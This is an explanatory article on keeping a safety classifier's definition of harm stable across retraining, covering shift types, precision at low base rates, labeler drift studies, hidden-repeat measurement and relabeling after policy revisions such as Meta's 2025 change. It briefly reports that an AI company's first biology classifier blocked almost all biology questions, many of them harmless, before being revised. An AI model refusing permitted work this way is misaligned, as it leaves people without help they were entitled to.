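# Keeping the definition of harm stable while safety classifiers are retrained

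## What a safety classifier counts as harm, and what can change it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content as harmful or allowed, or scores how likely it is to be harmful. Social media companies use safety classifiers to check posts and comments, and AI companies use them to check the requests people send to a chatbot and its replies. Companies keep retraining these models on newer examples, sometimes under newer rules, and every retraining can shift the boundary between what the classifier blocks and what it allows. Companies sometimes intend this shift, but it can also happen by accident. A person whose post has disappeared usually cannot tell whether the company intended the change.

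### Where safety classifiers sit

Moderation classifiers work on what people publish. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, makes its moderation log public. Its default moderation service attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat" to posts. The app then hides the post, puts a warning in front of it or just shows the label, depending on the label and the reader's settings. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, studied the labels on 10.6 million posts from 2025. The median "porn" label arrived 7.1 seconds after the post, which points to automated labeling, while the median "rude" label took 8.4 days, which suggests human review.

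Developers who don't have their own classifier can use someone else's. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Moderation* describes a free service that takes text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag, along with a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, and the developer decides what to do about it.

A refusal classifier screens requests to an AI model, or the model's outputs, and can block or reroute them. Anthropic runs several on its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they look for offensive hacking, biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow set of AI development tasks. When one fires, a less capable model may answer instead. The checks also cover the files,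 search results and stored memory that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

For the people affected by a safety classifier, harm is in effect whatever the classifier flags as harmful. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general, arguing that because there is no agreed formal definition of safety, the deployed classifier serves as one in practice.

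### From the policy to the decision

That working definition comes out of a chain. The policy is the written statement of what counts as harmful. Guidelines turn the policy into detailed instructions for judging single items. Labelers, who may be people or AI models, follow the guidelines and mark a large number of examples as harmful or harmless. Training on those examples produces a model f, which gives any new item x a score f(x). Last comes the threshold t, and the decision is:

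**block if f(x) ≥ t**

In an invented example, someone posts "Somebody ought to slap that referee" under a football report. The site's policy forbids threats and the encouragement of violence. Its guidelines have no rule about jokes, and its labelers have marked most similar remarks as harmful. The model gives the message a score of 0.62, just above the threshold of 0.60, so the site blocks it.

Suppose the company now narrows the policy to serious threats. The new wording permits the message, but the site keeps blocking it because this kind of classifier doesn't take the policy as input. The company has to update the guidelines and the labels, then retrain the classifier, before the score changes. Sandoval and Topcu measured a similar gap by adding a clause to a policy that made it a violation for an assistant merely to agree to help with a harmful request. On one dataset, two classifiers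 that had not been trained on the clause caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had been trained on.

Changing the labeling guidelines can change how the message is classified, even if the policy stays the same. If the guidelines add the sentence "treat obvious exaggeration as harmless", labelers will pass remarks like this one, and the next model will probably score it well below 0.60. Even very small differences in wording matter. Since 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw told the public that a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the labelers' scheme joined the two conditions with "or",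 so either rudeness or the expected effect was enough for the label. The model therefore learned from a broader definition than the public one.

Labels can differ even when the policy and guidelines stay fixed. One labeler takes the referee message as a figure of speech and another takes it as incitement, so a two-to-one vote may depend on who was working that day. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in the development of OpenAI's moderation model. Imprecise instructions made labelers rely on their own judgment, and the inconsistent labels impaired the model's training. The team met regularly to discuss disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Labelers can also grow stricter or more lenient over time under the same instructions, which is called labeler drift.

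Retraining can also change a message's score. The referee message probably never appeared in the training data, so its score depends on the examples it resembles. Markov and colleagues noticed that their models could score the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful and only 4 were safe. Even if every label was correct, that mixture would still skew the model's scores. In the same way, adding a few thousand harmless football comments to the training set might lower the referee message's score from 0.62 to 0.55. An item like this, which the old version blocked and the new one allows, is called a flip.

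Changing the threshold has the fastest effect. Raising t from 0.60 to 0.70 immediately allows the message, along with everything else that scores between those two values. Keeping t fixed does not guarantee that the same messages will be flagged, because 0.60 picks out a different set once f changes. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration.

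### Three kinds of shift

A company could keep all of this fixed and still get different results next year, because the content changes too. Let x be an item's content and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. P(x) describes how often each kind of content arrives, P(y) gives the share of items that are harmful, and P(y|x) is the probability that an item with content x is harmful.

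**Input shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this "pure covariate drift". If a cycling forum opens a Portuguese section, the definition of an insult doesn't change, but a classifier trained on English has had few Portuguese examples to learn from. Markov and colleagues found a similar gap between public datasets, which contain short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, and OpenAI's own traffic, which contains longer prompts. Adding 60,000 labeled samples of that traffic to the training data raised their self-harm detection score from 0.086 to 0.621 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain presumably came from having more training data, whatever its source.

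**Base-rate shift** is a change in P(y). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls the pure case "prior probability shift", where harmful posts look the same as before and only their share changes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has a likely example. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. But measured P(y) can also rise because labeling changes. Prevalence of the same category had also risen in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labeled the samples behind the estimate, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

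**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), so that the same content now deserves a different label. This happens, for example, when a harmless word becomes a coded slur or the company revises its policy on jokes about violence. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term more broadly for any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which includes all three shifts. The narrow sense is more useful for moderation because only a change in P(y|x) makes the old labels wrong, though the other two shifts can also make the classifier less accurate.

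### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three ratios describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. In the standard definitions, which Google sets out in its documentation for developers, they are:

- Recall = harmful items blocked ÷ all harmful items
- False-positive rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items
- Precision = harmful items blocked ÷ all items blocked

Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives and increases misses, so precision tends to rise as recall falls. A classifier can do very well on one and badly on the other. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that the moderation service had labeled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels, a precision of 0.837. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which puts recall at 0.222. The recall figure is rough because the researchers judged the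 posts themselves and a random thousand may not contain many harmful ones, but the gap is still too wide to ignore when a company publishes precision alone. Meta reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026. Those figures measure only how often removals were correct, so a system that removed only the most blatant posts could match them.

Precision also depends on the traffic. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and 10,000 messages arrive.

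| | 10% of messages harmful | 1% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages blocked | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless messages | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 180 | 198 |
| All messages blocked | 1,080 | 288 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Its precision collapses because the harmful messages have become scarce while the harmless ones, and the mistakes about them, have not. With π for the harmful share, the general formula is:

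precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Real base rates are often lower than 1%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and at that rate the classifier in the table would have a precision under 2%. A low base rate can also change which of two systems looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images, including an ensemble whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images are synthetic, precision is 0.57 for the single detector and 0.13 for the ensemble, which reverses the conclusion suggested by the main results. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, found that Qwen2.5-32B performed best in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did better when at most 5% of content was harmful.

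Precision is the probability that an item is harmful given that the classifier blocked it. A shift in the base rate can therefore change what a block, or a score of 0.62, implies about an item, even though the policy and the meaning of the words stay the same. *Fusion Under Component Failure* advises practitioners to derive their thresholds from their own base rate. This is sensible advice for keeping errors down, but it makes it harder to keep the definition of harm stable. If threats become rarer on the football site, precision drops, and an engineer who raises t to restore it will let the referee message through, even though nobody's judgment of the message has changed.

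### Chosen and unchosen changes

The engineer's adjustment counts as an unchosen change here because, although the engineer chose the new number, no one decided that remarks about slapping referees should be acceptable. A change is chosen when someone revises the policy because they think certain content should be classified differently.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate change that affected most of the chain. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that many were harmless. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, took comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.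 Anthropic meant to let through questions about lab results or symptoms, among others, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether it meant to allow every newly allowed request. A deliberate change can also cause unintended ones, and finding them requires comparing the two versions item by item, for instance on a reference set, a fixed collection of items with fixed labels.

A change that one party chooses can also affect another party that didn't choose it. When OpenAI upgrades its moderation model, the boundary moves for a developer who set a threshold on the old model's scores.

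A classifier's definition of harm sometimes has to change, for two reasons. The first is that new harms appear. Hartmann and colleagues harshly criticize Jigsaw for not announcing its updates, but they accept that evolving slurs and coded language warranted retraining. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a model that covers harm categories its predecessor did not. The second reason is that old rules turn out to be wrong, or too blunt to keep, as with the first biology classifier on Fable 5. A stable definition of harm is therefore one that changes only when someone decides to change it, for a reason they can state.

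Even a deliberate change to a moderation rule can be hard to assess afterwards, because it may also change what is measured. In June 2026 the campaign group CCDH reported that threats to US lawmakers had spiked after Meta eased its moderation, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both statements can be true, because threats and hateful conduct are different categories. Meta's reports also track only violating content, so they no longer count comments that a looser policy permits. Settling the matter would require judging comments from before and after the change by the same rules.

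## How labelers' standards shift under unchanged guidelines

Labelers may judge similar comments differently over time, even when their guidelines stay the same. If enough of them become stricter about remarks like "Somebody ought to slap that referee", the next classifier learns the stricter standard from their labels, even though nobody at the company chose it.

The most careful experiments on this problem were done outside moderation, with subjects who judged dots, faces and research ideas. There is less evidence from harm labeling.

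### When harmful items become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens to a category when examples of it become scarce. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 trials. The students were never told whether their answers were right.

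The researchers compared the first 200 answers with the last 200. The group with the even mix judged each shade much as before, but the other group had begun to call ambiguous shades in the middle of the range blue, though it had rejected them earlier. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

In a second experiment, the students knew that blue dots would become rarer, but their judgments still shifted. In a third, the researchers told some students to judge each color the same way throughout, and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted. According to the study's statistical model, the bonus offer weakened the effect somewhat, but the instruction alone did not. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more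 common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

Two more experiments replaced the dots with tasks closer to social judgment. In one, 48 students began to see milder faces as threats as the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short research proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to 4.12%, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

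The ethics task is the most similar to moderation, since the students read text at their own pace and decided whether to allow it. But they had no guidelines, and a labeler's standards have less room to shift when there is a long written definition. They could still shift on the referee message, because the site's guidelines have no rule about jokes.

If the effect carries over to moderation, a change in how common harmful posts are can change how labelers judge individual posts. Suppose a platform bans its most abusive users and severe threats almost disappear from the labeling queue. Labelers may then start marking milder remarks as threats. The new training data would look like evidence of concept drift even though the correct label for those remarks had not changed, and the platform would underestimate how much its bans had reduced threats. A platform could also cause the same change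 in labeling by changing how it selects posts for labeling, because labelers see the mix in their queue, not the mix on the site.

### With and without feedback

Earlier research had found the opposite. In a simulated baggage check, people missed considerably more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) attributes the contradiction largely to whether people find out if their answers were right.

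The analysis of an online version of the dot task covered 51 people, each of whom did it twice. They learned after every answer whether it was correct in one version, and got no feedback in the other. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and said some plainly blue dots were not blue.

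Lyu and colleagues propose that people adjust their standards based on what they can keep track of. Someone without feedback notices that they are pressing "not blue" more and more often, suspects they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensates by saying "blue" more readily. Someone with feedback notices their mistakes instead. Once nine dots in ten are not blue, most mistakes are false alarms, so that person becomes more reluctant to say "blue".

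A moderation queue mostly resembles the condition without feedback. Labelers mark posts without being told the correct answer, since a company that already had it would not need the label. This suggests that they will mark more borderline posts as harmful when harmful posts become rare. But labelers in real queues usually get some feedback. They may discuss disputed cases, as OpenAI's team did, or hear about successful appeals. If most appeals concern removed posts, labelers will hear more about wrongful removals than about harmful posts they let through, which would presumably make them more lenient. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of delayed or partial feedback still need testing.

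In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 48 people sort rounded and bumpy shapes. Those who began without feedback widened the category as it became rare, but those who had first done the task with feedback did not widen it when the feedback stopped. Training with known answers might protect against the effect, at least for a while. The researchers also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became more conservative about rare matches when they had feedback and did not shift in either direction without it. A company can't predict from these experiments which way its labelers' standards will move, so it has to measure the shift.

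### A failed replication, and AI models

A later study failed to replicate the effect, though for reasons that leave the question open. In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported that young women judged more bodies as overweight after thin bodies became more common in a series of pictures. Clearer Thinking, which repeats recently published psychology experiments, reran this one in 2024 with 201 women. The key coefficient was a nonsignificant 0.53, compared with 3.85 in the original.

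The replication team attributed its result to the design it had copied from the original study. That design put the ambiguous bodies in the category that became rare, so participants seldom saw the pictures on which their judgment was most likely to change. One of these pictures accounted for only 51 of the 20,000 presentations in the replication's closing trials. The original study had the same flaw but twice as many participants. Clearer Thinking therefore does not treat its result as strong evidence against the effect, and the original finding is also less secure than one would think from its coefficient.

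The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), cite follow-up work in which changing the share of thin male bodies did not bias young men's judgments. They question whether the effect is a general feature of human categorization. They also tested for it in a simple AI model, a small recurrent neural network that carries information from one input to the next. They trained the network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. The network shifted toward the common category rather than broadening the rare one. On a test set with few examples of the rare category, it found only 61% of them, although 99% of the items it put in that category belonged there.

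This resembles what people do with feedback, perhaps because training corrects a network's errors against known answers. Albrecht and Spektor, however, classify their network as having no feedback because it received none during testing. Either way, a network with a single hidden unit is a poor stand-in for the large language models that now label content.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested language models on long texts containing harmful sentences. When harmful sentences made up a smaller share of the text, the models found a smaller proportion of them, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The same models flagged more sentences when they saw each one alone. A run of harmless posts cannot affect an AI labeler that receives one post per prompt, because it has no memory of earlier posts. But a labeler that receives posts in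 batches might label a post differently depending on the other posts in the batch. AI labelers can also drift for other reasons, such as a model update.

### Criteria drift

Labelers can also change their standards because of what the items contain. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

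Participants' standards shifted in two ways. Sometimes they saw a new type of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. At other times they reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead twice failed an output only to stay consistent with previous grades, which made the grades look more stable than the participant's opinion was.

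Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also found criteria drift among experts and ordinary users in nutrition and math teaching. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing a model's answer. In the second round, experts, ordinary users and language models all based their criteria on features of the answer, so their criteria became more alike.

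Both studies let people write their own criteria, which labelers normally aren't allowed to do. Labelers can still reinterpret the criteria they are given, as the two participants did with proper nouns. After seeing a hundred jokes about referees, a labeler may decide that such remarks are harmless banter and start reading "encouragement of violence" more narrowly without telling anyone. If the labeler reports the problem and the company adds a rule about jokes, the same reinterpretation becomes a deliberate change.

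Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria given more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, which keep meeting cases that existing standards did not anticipate. Their study was too short to test whether criteria eventually settle, but online abuse also keeps changing, so a moderation team has little reason to expect its interpretations to settle by themselves.

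### Error or learning

Researchers can measure how much individual labelers change by giving them the same items twice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labeling about 175 others, then labeled the first 30 again from scratch.

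The researchers measured each person's agreement with their own earlier labels using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The mean was 0.442. Experts in psychology and communication were more consistent (0.514) than the teachers, parents and adolescents (0.394). The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the original labels were kept in the second round, so monitoring the total alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

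Markiewicz and colleagues argue that some of the change was learning. In the second round, people often replaced a vague label with a more specific one, worked faster, and felt more confident. Agreement among the experts rose slightly. Language models also did better with the later labels. With 30 labeled dialogues in its prompt, a model's score for matching the labels on other dialogues rose from 0.521 with first-round labels to 0.536 with second-round ones.

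The model result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The researchers had no independent set of correct answers. They scored the models against labels that the same 25 people had produced between the two rounds, so the higher score may only mean that the last labels were closer to the middle ones than the first labels were. The researchers also held a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings, which could have changed people's labels as well as practice. Some learning still seems likely, particularly among the experts, but the study's results aren't enough to clearly separate it from inconsistency.

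When the labelers for a safety classifier change their standards, the company's response should depend on the reason. If they have learned to apply the guidelines better, their old labels are faulty and need replacing. If they have become careless or adopted a rule that isn't in the guidelines, the new labels are the problem. In either case, the boundary of what counts as harmful can move without anyone deciding to move it.

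### Evidence from harm labeling

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommended checking whether labelers agree with their own earlier labels, and its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech labeling work that had done so. According to Markiewicz and colleagues, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran observed in 2023 that this agreement diminished over time.

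A change of labelers can easily look like drift in their standards. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three people labeled each round of items. When a new person joined, exact agreement among the three fell from 0.62 to 0.39. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the two returning labelers marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

A labeler can also be unusually strict without drifting. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok hate speech, one of six labelers marked 34–37% of items as anti-immigrant across a pilot and the main round, while the others marked 16–29%. Suppose a labeler who marks 36% of posts does a tenth of the work, and colleagues who mark 22% do the rest. The team marks 23.4% overall. If the strict labeler takes on half the work, the figure rises to 29%, even though no labeler's standard has changed.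 To detect drift, a company therefore has to compare each labeler's work with their own earlier work.

High agreement within a team does not rule out drift. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a Myanmar project in which labelers discussed their decisions in pairs, and average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. That is a good result for consistency, but people who discuss every disputed case can also shift their standards together.

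In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) assume that reviewers change and try to work around it. Their system chooses whether a classifier or a human should judge each item, using information about when the human is usually accurate and how accurate they have been recently. On hate-speech tweets, it improved accuracy by 0.88 to 1.35 percentage points over a system that ignored time. But the reviewers on that task were simulated and programmed to tire, to warm up and then tire, or to improve with practice. The result therefore shows what a company could gain if its moderators behaved in these ways, but doesn't provide evidence that they do.

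Mou and colleagues' evidence of real drift comes from an existing image-labeling dataset, where they found nine people who had passed the attention checks but became more than ten points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. They treat drift as a loss of accuracy against a fixed correct answer, which suits pictures of cats and trucks better than borderline insults. They say their system still needs validation with real moderators.

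### Hidden repeats

A company can measure drift in its labelers' standards by putting old items back into the queue without telling them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method on 63 researchers who rated research ideas from 0 to 10. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by humans. Participants did not know in advance that the human idea would be the same both times.

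Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to choose ideas more like those the participants had rated highly. Ratings of the AI ideas then rose by 0.29 points, but the rating of the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each person's drift from that person's ratings, the average gain became a loss of 0.156 points.

Both numbers are uncertain. The rise in the repeated idea was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so the system may have improved a little or become worse. One repeated idea per person is too few to estimate either number precisely. Still, the study shows that a team without the repeated idea could have reported progress that its data did not support.

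The same subtraction works for harm labels. In an invented example, a team labels 2,000 randomly chosen posts in January and 2,000 new ones in July. In July the company also hides a random 1,000 of the January posts in the queue and returns each to its original labeler.

| | Marked harmful in January | Marked harmful in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts each time | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 260 of 2,000 (13%) | +3 points |
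| The same 1,000 posts | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) | +2 points |
| Change left after subtraction | | | +1 point |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the apparent change in the new posts: 13% − 10% = 3 points.
2. Find the drift on the repeated posts: 12% − 10% = 2 points.
3. Subtract the drift from the apparent change: 3 − 2 = 1 point.

Two-thirds of the apparent rise in harmful posts therefore came from the shift in labelers' standards. The remaining one-point rise has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the company can't be confident that harmful content increased.

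The individual posts behind the two-point drift are also worth checking. Suppose the labelers changed 35 posts from harmless to harmful and 15 from harmful to harmless. Random inconsistency would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, and would rarely produce a split as uneven as 35 to 15, so the labelers have probably become stricter. If the split had been 25 to 25, the drift would have been zero, but the labelers would still have changed their minds about 50 posts.

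The repeated posts need to be chosen at random. If the company repeated only posts that labelers had marked harmful, every changed label would go from harmful to harmless, and ordinary inconsistency would look like growing leniency. The subtraction also assumes that labelers drift by the same amount on old and new posts, which is more plausible when the two sets contain a similar mix. When harm is rare, a random sample may include few borderline posts, so a company may want a second set of difficult cases. That set can reveal drift earlier, but the company shouldn't subtract its result from figures for ordinary traffic.

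The repeats have to stay hidden because a labeler who recognizes one may copy the old answer to stay consistent, like the participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues. Waiting several weeks before repeating a post helps, though labelers may still recognize memorable ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest a related method for medical screening, in which experts occasionally receive cases with known answers and learn at once whether they were right. This feedback might keep their standards stable, but it could also change how they judge later cases, so a company that wants to measure shifts without that influence should give no feedback on some repeats.

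Relabeling old posts shows which labels changed, but not whether the old or new label is correct. A labeler who now marks an old post as harmful may have become stricter, may understand the guidelines better, or may have learned that a word in it has since become a slur. Someone with authority over the policy has to read the posts whose labels changed and decide which label the next classifier should learn.

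## Revising the guidelines and relabeling old data

When a company revises its guidelines so that labelers judge some content differently, some of the labels already in its training data become wrong. Unless someone finds and corrects them, the next classifier will learn partly from the old rules.

### Meta's 2025 revision

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed the category "hateful conduct". The change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy shows that the company now allows insults about mental illness "when based on gender or sexual orientation", though it still forbids them when they target people for their religion, for example. Meta also deleted a ban on claiming that a protected group does not exist, and it now allows arguments that one gender should not hold military, police or teaching jobs.

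Meta made this revision deliberately. Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the same day that he wanted to remove restrictions that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

A company in this position would have to sort through its old labels. A post calling a religious group mentally ill would keep its "harmful" label, while the same claim about gay people would need a new one. A labeler with only the public text could not tell whether a post saying "I hate" some protected group should keep its "harmful" label. Meta has deleted "I hate" and "I despise" from its examples of contempt, but the policy's introduction still says that Meta removes expressions of contempt.

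Even a full record of the edits is easy to misread. Schneider lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the content Meta now allows, but The Independent noticed that Meta had moved that ban to another paragraph. The newspaper also explains that Meta's moderators apply far more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret. Only someone with access to those rules could relabel the old posts reliably.

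The revision's effect on what Meta removes is also hard to measure. Facebook took down 5.8 million pieces of hateful content in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. When an Australian royal commission asked Meta's policy director for a plausible explanation in July 2026, he said he did not know, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta had also cut back its automated detection in January 2025 and started relying more on user reports, so the new definition probably accounts for only part of the fall.

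### What a classifier learns from mixed labels

In an invented example, a football site loosens its guidelines on joking threats, such as the remark about slapping the referee. Labelers marked 60% of these remarks as harmful under the old guidelines and mark 20% under the new ones. The site retrains its classifier when three quarters of the labels in the training set are old. The share of these remarks with a "harmful" label is then:

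0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%

Neither version of the guidelines supports a figure of 50%. But a classifier that can't tell the remarks apart will give them all a score of about 0.50, because the usual training methods reward scores that match the share of harmful labels. As the site collects more new labels, the score falls. Suppose its threshold is 0.45:

| Share of labels that are old | Score for joking threats | Decision |
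|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | Block |
| 75% | 0.50 | Block |
| 50% | 0.40 | Allow |
| 25% | 0.30 | Allow |
| 0% | 0.20 | Allow |

The decision changes when the share of old labels drops below 62.5%. The company chose the new rule, but when it takes effect depends on how fast the labelers work and when an engineer next retrains the model.

A more capable classifier can be slower to adopt the new rule. Suppose the revision exempts only obvious jokes. Of the borderline remarks, 20% are harmful under both versions, 40% are harmless under both, and 40% are jokes that were harmful only under the old version. A classifier that recognizes these jokes will score them at about 0.75, since three quarters of their labels are old, and the site will keep blocking all of them. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem, because if the test set has the same mixture of labels, blocking the jokes will match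 75% of their labels and appear correct.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured the effect of a guideline revision at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Twenty expert moderators labeled 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, using four levels of risk. The revision, which included new exemptions, then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned language model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

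One would expect roughly this result from a model still applying the old labels. If it had labeled 77% of posts correctly and a fifth of the labels then changed, it would be correct on about 62%, plus a few more where an old mistake happened to match the new label.

### Relabel, discard or keep a record

The company has several ways to deal with its old labels. Suppose the football site has 30,000 of them, including 3,000 on joking threats. Labelers marked 1,800 of those threats "harmful", but only 600 should keep that label under the revised guidelines. The revision has therefore made 1,200 labels wrong, or 4% of the total. If a labeler can judge 100 posts an hour, the options compare as follows.

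| Remedy | Labeling time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 300 hours | Labelers also change labels that the revision did not affect |
| Relabel only the joking threats | 30 hours | The search for them misses some |
| Discard all old labels | None | The site loses 28,800 correct labels |
| Store the guideline version with each label | Almost none | Wrong labels stay in the data until someone acts on the record |

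*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper from Spotify, calls relabeling old data after a revision "often impractical". Besides its cost, relabeling can introduce changes unrelated to the revision. If labelers change their minds about 5% of the 27,000 posts that the revision did not affect, they will alter 1,350 labels, more than the revision itself changed. The company would need to check those changes separately to keep labeler drift out of the new training set.

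Relabeling only the affected posts takes less work and is safer, provided the company can find them. This is easier when a company loosens a rule, because its old "harmless" labels stay correct. The football site, for example, would only have to review the 1,800 posts labeled harmful, which takes 18 hours. When a company tightens a rule, the posts it needs to find are among those labeled harmless. These usually make up most of the data, and labelers had no reason to mark the borderline ones.

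*CoPE* (2025), which describes a small moderation model, suggests a way to narrow the search for old labels that need changing. Its developers had a language model write a second version of a policy, used AI to label the same content under both versions, and reviewed by hand only the items whose labels differed. They did this to find ambiguous wording, but a company could compare its old and new guidelines the same way. However, reviewers would miss any post that the AI mislabeled the same way under both.

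An older check for bad labels would probably fail after a guideline revision. For OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited items had the wrong label, they relabeled every flagged item.

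This is a sensible way to find scattered mistakes. But on the football site, both halves would contain mostly old labels for the exempted jokes, so both models would learn the old rule and flag the new labels as mistakes. Auditors using the new guidelines would find nothing wrong with the flagged items, and the old labels would stay.

Throwing out the old labels avoids mixing them with new ones, but it is wasteful, especially for rare harms. Markov and colleagues found so little self-harm content in their traffic that they generated artificial examples to train on. A company in that situation can't easily replace thousands of real labeled examples.

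In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) found that old labels can be very useful after categories change. In one of their image-classification tests, the old categories were broad biological groups and the new ones were species. A model trained from scratch on only the new labels reached about 65% accuracy. Training first on the old labels and then on the new ones raised this to 73.64%, and training on both together raised it to 82.98%. Adding information about how the old and new categories were related raised it to 84.34%, nearly matching the 84.51% for a model that had new labels on every image. They therefore recommend using a fixed labeling budget to label new images rather than relabel old ones.

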